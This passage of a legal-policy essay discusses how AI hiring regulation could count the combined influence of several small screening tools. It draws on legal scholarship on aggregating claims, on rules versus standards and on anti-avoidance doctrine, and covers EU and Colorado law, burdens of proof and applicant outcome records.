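Even outside AI, courts often refuse to consider separate claims together. Porat and Posner (2012), in *Aggregation and Law*, give the example of someone who wants to cancel a contract on two independent grounds, fraud and a serious breach. She can show a 40% probability of each. The probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, above the 50% she needs. She usually loses anyway, because courts test each claim separately.

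Porat and Posner call this factual aggregation because the doubt is about what happened. In normative aggregation, the facts are certain, but each wrong falls slightly short of justifying a remedy on its own. For example, one party might make misleading remarks that aren't quite fraud, then break the contract in a way that isn't quite serious enough for the other party to cancel it. Porat and Posner think there is a case for letting the two wrongs together justify cancellation.

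Split AI systems mostly raise the normative problem. People can agree that each of the five screening tools changed 4% of the decisions and still disagree about whether the law should count the tools' combined influence when each one's influence is too small to count individually.

They argue that courts separate claims to make the law easier to learn and apply, but that this discards morally relevant information, especially where the law sets a sharp threshold for something that varies by degree. They consider the position that courts should aggregate claims whenever doing so takes little effort, although they admit that courts may struggle to know when that is. For split software it should often take little effort, because a formula already combines the outputs and the employer has kept them.

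A common objection to aggregation is that there may be no shared scale for deciding how much near-fraud and how much near-breach add up to a whole wrong. Porat and Posner answer that courts already combine unlike considerations, and that the boundaries between legal claims are institutional rather than moral. The objection is weaker still for software, because even though a label about skills and a label about job history measure different things, a regulator can express the influence of both as a share of decisions.

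They also argue that a single court must hear all the claims to aggregate them. If four regulators each investigated one labelling vendor, each might correctly find very little, and nobody would examine the ranking. An investigation that begins with the employer avoids this.

Aggregation can also help defendants. A claim with two independent elements, each 60% likely, has only a 36% chance of being true, so Porat and Posner would let defendants ask for aggregation too. A vendor might ask for it if a later tool always reversed what the vendor's tool had done. That should be a good defence when the reversal helps the same people, because M for the pair would then be zero. It wouldn't have helped Connecticut in *Teal*, because M measures each person's result separately.

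*Implementing Aggregation in Law* (2013), a reply in the same journal, objects that the proposal lacks a clear method for working out the remedy, and suggests a "median outcome rule" for civil claims for damages. AI regulators can mostly avoid this problem because they only have to decide whether the duties apply, and the duties are the same whether one tool or five crossed the threshold.

### Spreadsheets, search boxes and other side effects

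A joint-influence test that counted all software would cover far more than split scoring models. It would cover a café owner who sorts 12 applicants by years of experience in a spreadsheet. It would also cover a recruiter who searches her inbox for "forklift" and never sees applicants who wrote "lift truck", and that search may have more influence than any of the four labels.

Excluding these tools by name leaves a loophole, because an employer can build a ranking out of a database or a search engine. Colorado's exclusion for chatbots is a better model. It applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision and its usage policy prohibits that use. The condition covers what "a person" intends, which seems to include the employer, so an ordinary customer-service bot would stay outside the law unless someone used it to choose whom to hire.

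A law could also exempt small employers, for example by covering only vacancies with more than 100 applicants. An employer could then avoid the law by dividing a vacancy with 1,000 applicants into 11 smaller ones, much as an Irish developer could have divided a bog. Counting all the employer's applicants over a year would prevent that.

A definition can reasonably be broader when the duties it triggers cost less. Suppose a definition covers 100 harmful systems and, by mistake, 1,000 harmless ones. The mistake costs €200,000 if each harmless system must only post a €200 notice, but €100 million if each must go through testing and documentation that costs €100,000. These figures are invented, but a cost difference like this may explain why Colorado can reasonably set a lower threshold than the EU. A legislature could also use a broad definition for notices and records and a narrower one for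 expensive testing.

Uncertainty about how to classify a system is a separate problem. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act with an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them, and half of those in this group who answered a follow-up survey said they felt confident using the questionnaire without help. Of the other 67, who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. People with a clearly defined system found the task easier than people whose system had many functions or was still in development.

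The study measured how confident people were and how difficult they found the task, not whether they got the right answer. Nine of the 21 participants mentioned trouble with the rules on regulated products, not with the exemptions for minor tasks. Still, each participant had to think about only one system, usually their own. A joint-influence test would probably be harder because they would also need to know what other firms' tools do.

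In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gil Gasiola points out that a firm that misclassifies its system may be liable for breaking the rules or may follow stricter rules than it needs to, while the regulator fails to control the risk. He also warns that interactions between the Act's categories and exceptions may allow conflicting interpretations or even loopholes.

### Rules, standards and anti-avoidance

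Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is settled before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or regulator supplies afterwards. A list of exempt tasks is closer to a rule, and "materially influence" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later.

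The more often people have to apply a law, the more worthwhile it is to write it as a rule rather than a standard. Suppose a rule costs €5 million to write and €500 to apply to one system, while a standard costs €500,000 to write and €5,000 to apply. The standard is cheaper for fewer than 1,000 systems, and the rule is cheaper for more than 1,000. Employers and vendors will have to classify many thousands of hiring tools, which favours rules.

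Kaplow adds that when people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it. A clear exemption in an AI law lets a small vendor comply without a lawyer. But the clearer the threshold, the easier it also is for an employer to avoid the law by splitting its tools to fit the exemption.

Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, so the options go beyond a precise rule or a vague standard. "Any software that ranks applicants" is a simple rule. "Any set of outputs with M above 5%, using the random baseline" is a complicated one, but a vendor that knew the whole pipeline could still apply it in advance. The most workable design seems to be a short rule for the obvious cases, covering anything that scores, ranks or filters people, and a joint-influence standard for arrangements nobody foresaw, so that most firms would need only the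 rule.

Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, explains the value of such a backstop. When tax rates rise, people report less taxable income, partly because they rearrange their affairs. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of taxable income. Anti-avoidance doctrines make rearrangement less useful, which lowers this elasticity and makes the tax system more efficient. But the doctrines can't identify avoidance perfectly, so they also distort taxpayers' behaviour.

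Suppose complying with the duties on a hiring model costs an employer €20,000, and splitting the model to avoid them costs €5,000. If a hundred employers split their models, they spend €500,000 and applicants gain nothing. An aggregation rule, which treats the parts as one system, removes the reason to spend that money. Now suppose the rule also covers ten employers whose separate tools were harmless and useful, and they give up those tools to avoid the paperwork. That loss counts against the rule but doesn't make it a bad one, because its value depends on how often it catches harmless tools.

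This is a reason to exempt clerical tools by measuring their mistakes, as described above, and to avoid penalizing firms that honestly misjudged the joint effect. It is also a reason not to base coverage on motive, because an employer who fears that a regulator will mistake a modular design for avoidance may buy one opaque model instead, which would be worse for applicants.

### Registers, burdens of proof and outcome records

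A definition that covers split systems does little good if no one can find them. The EU's public register of exempted systems helps a little. Gil Gasiola treats these systems as a separate "non-high risk" level because the AI Act gives them their own rules, including registration. The register would be more useful if each entry also stated what kind of output the tool produces and which products it connects to. Vendors already advertise their integrations, so they could easily fill in the extra field. The register would still miss an employer's own spreadsheet, and it relies on vendors that claim exemptions being honest enough to register.

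The burden of proof probably matters more. The EU's draft places it on the provider that claims an exemption. If the regulator has to prove joint influence, the employer wins when nobody has kept the records needed to calculate M. If the employer has to disprove it, the missing records count against the employer, which was the only party that could have kept them.

The burden is less fair to vendors. A firm that sells a document labeller to 500 customers can show what the tool does and how it is advertised, but it can't prove that no customer has used it in a ranking. A sensible way to divide the burden would be to make each vendor justify the exemption for its own product, and make whoever combined the products justify any claim that together they don't influence the decision.

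One response is to place duties on whoever assembles the tools, and Colorado's law partly does this. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a tool so that it becomes covered, and the law releases the original developer if an unaffiliated person has changed the tool's intended use. A consultant who connected four labelling tools and sold the result as a ranking product could therefore be a developer. But an employer that connected the same tools for itself would still be only a deployer, even though applicants would be no better off.

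The EU is more likely to treat that employer as a provider, but a provider's duties include documentation the employer can't write. A narrower duty would suit assemblers better. They would have to run the complete pipeline on test cases before using it, measure the combined influence of its parts, check the results for each group, and name someone with the authority to change or stop it. None of this requires access to the models. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment with AI teams offers some support for giving someone that authority, though mainly from one of its two tasks.

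The duty could fall on the organisation that chose to show a manager ten labels on a screen, even if it claims that it hasn't assembled anything because she only reads them.

All of these devices work better with records of outcomes, but existing record-keeping duties mostly cover software. Under Colorado's law, employers may have to keep records such as version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risk. An employer could keep all of those and still not know how many low-ranked CVs anyone opened.

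A useful record would be short, listing for each applicant every tool's output, any total or rank, whether a person opened the file and for how long, and the result. Investigators could use it to measure the software's influence, count rejections that no one had reviewed, and notice if a ranking was being used as a cut-off, all without first deciding which components counted as AI. The record would also help them apply Colorado's definition of meaningful human review, which requires a reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not to "default to the system output".

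Keeping records also creates problems. They contain personal data about people the employer never hired, so a law should limit how long employers keep them and who may see them. Checking for discrimination also requires data on race, sex or age, which many employers don't hold and some applicants won't want to give. An employer may worry that its own logs will become evidence in a lawsuit, as some New York employers seem to have worried about their audits. And a manager who knows that the system counts opened files can open 950 of them in 19 minutes without reading them.

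That last trick would at least show up in the timings, whereas an employer who keeps no logs has nothing to falsify. Outcome records are also the least burdensome of these measures for an honest employer, since most hiring software already stores nearly everything on the list. The main change would be a legal duty not to delete these records too soon.
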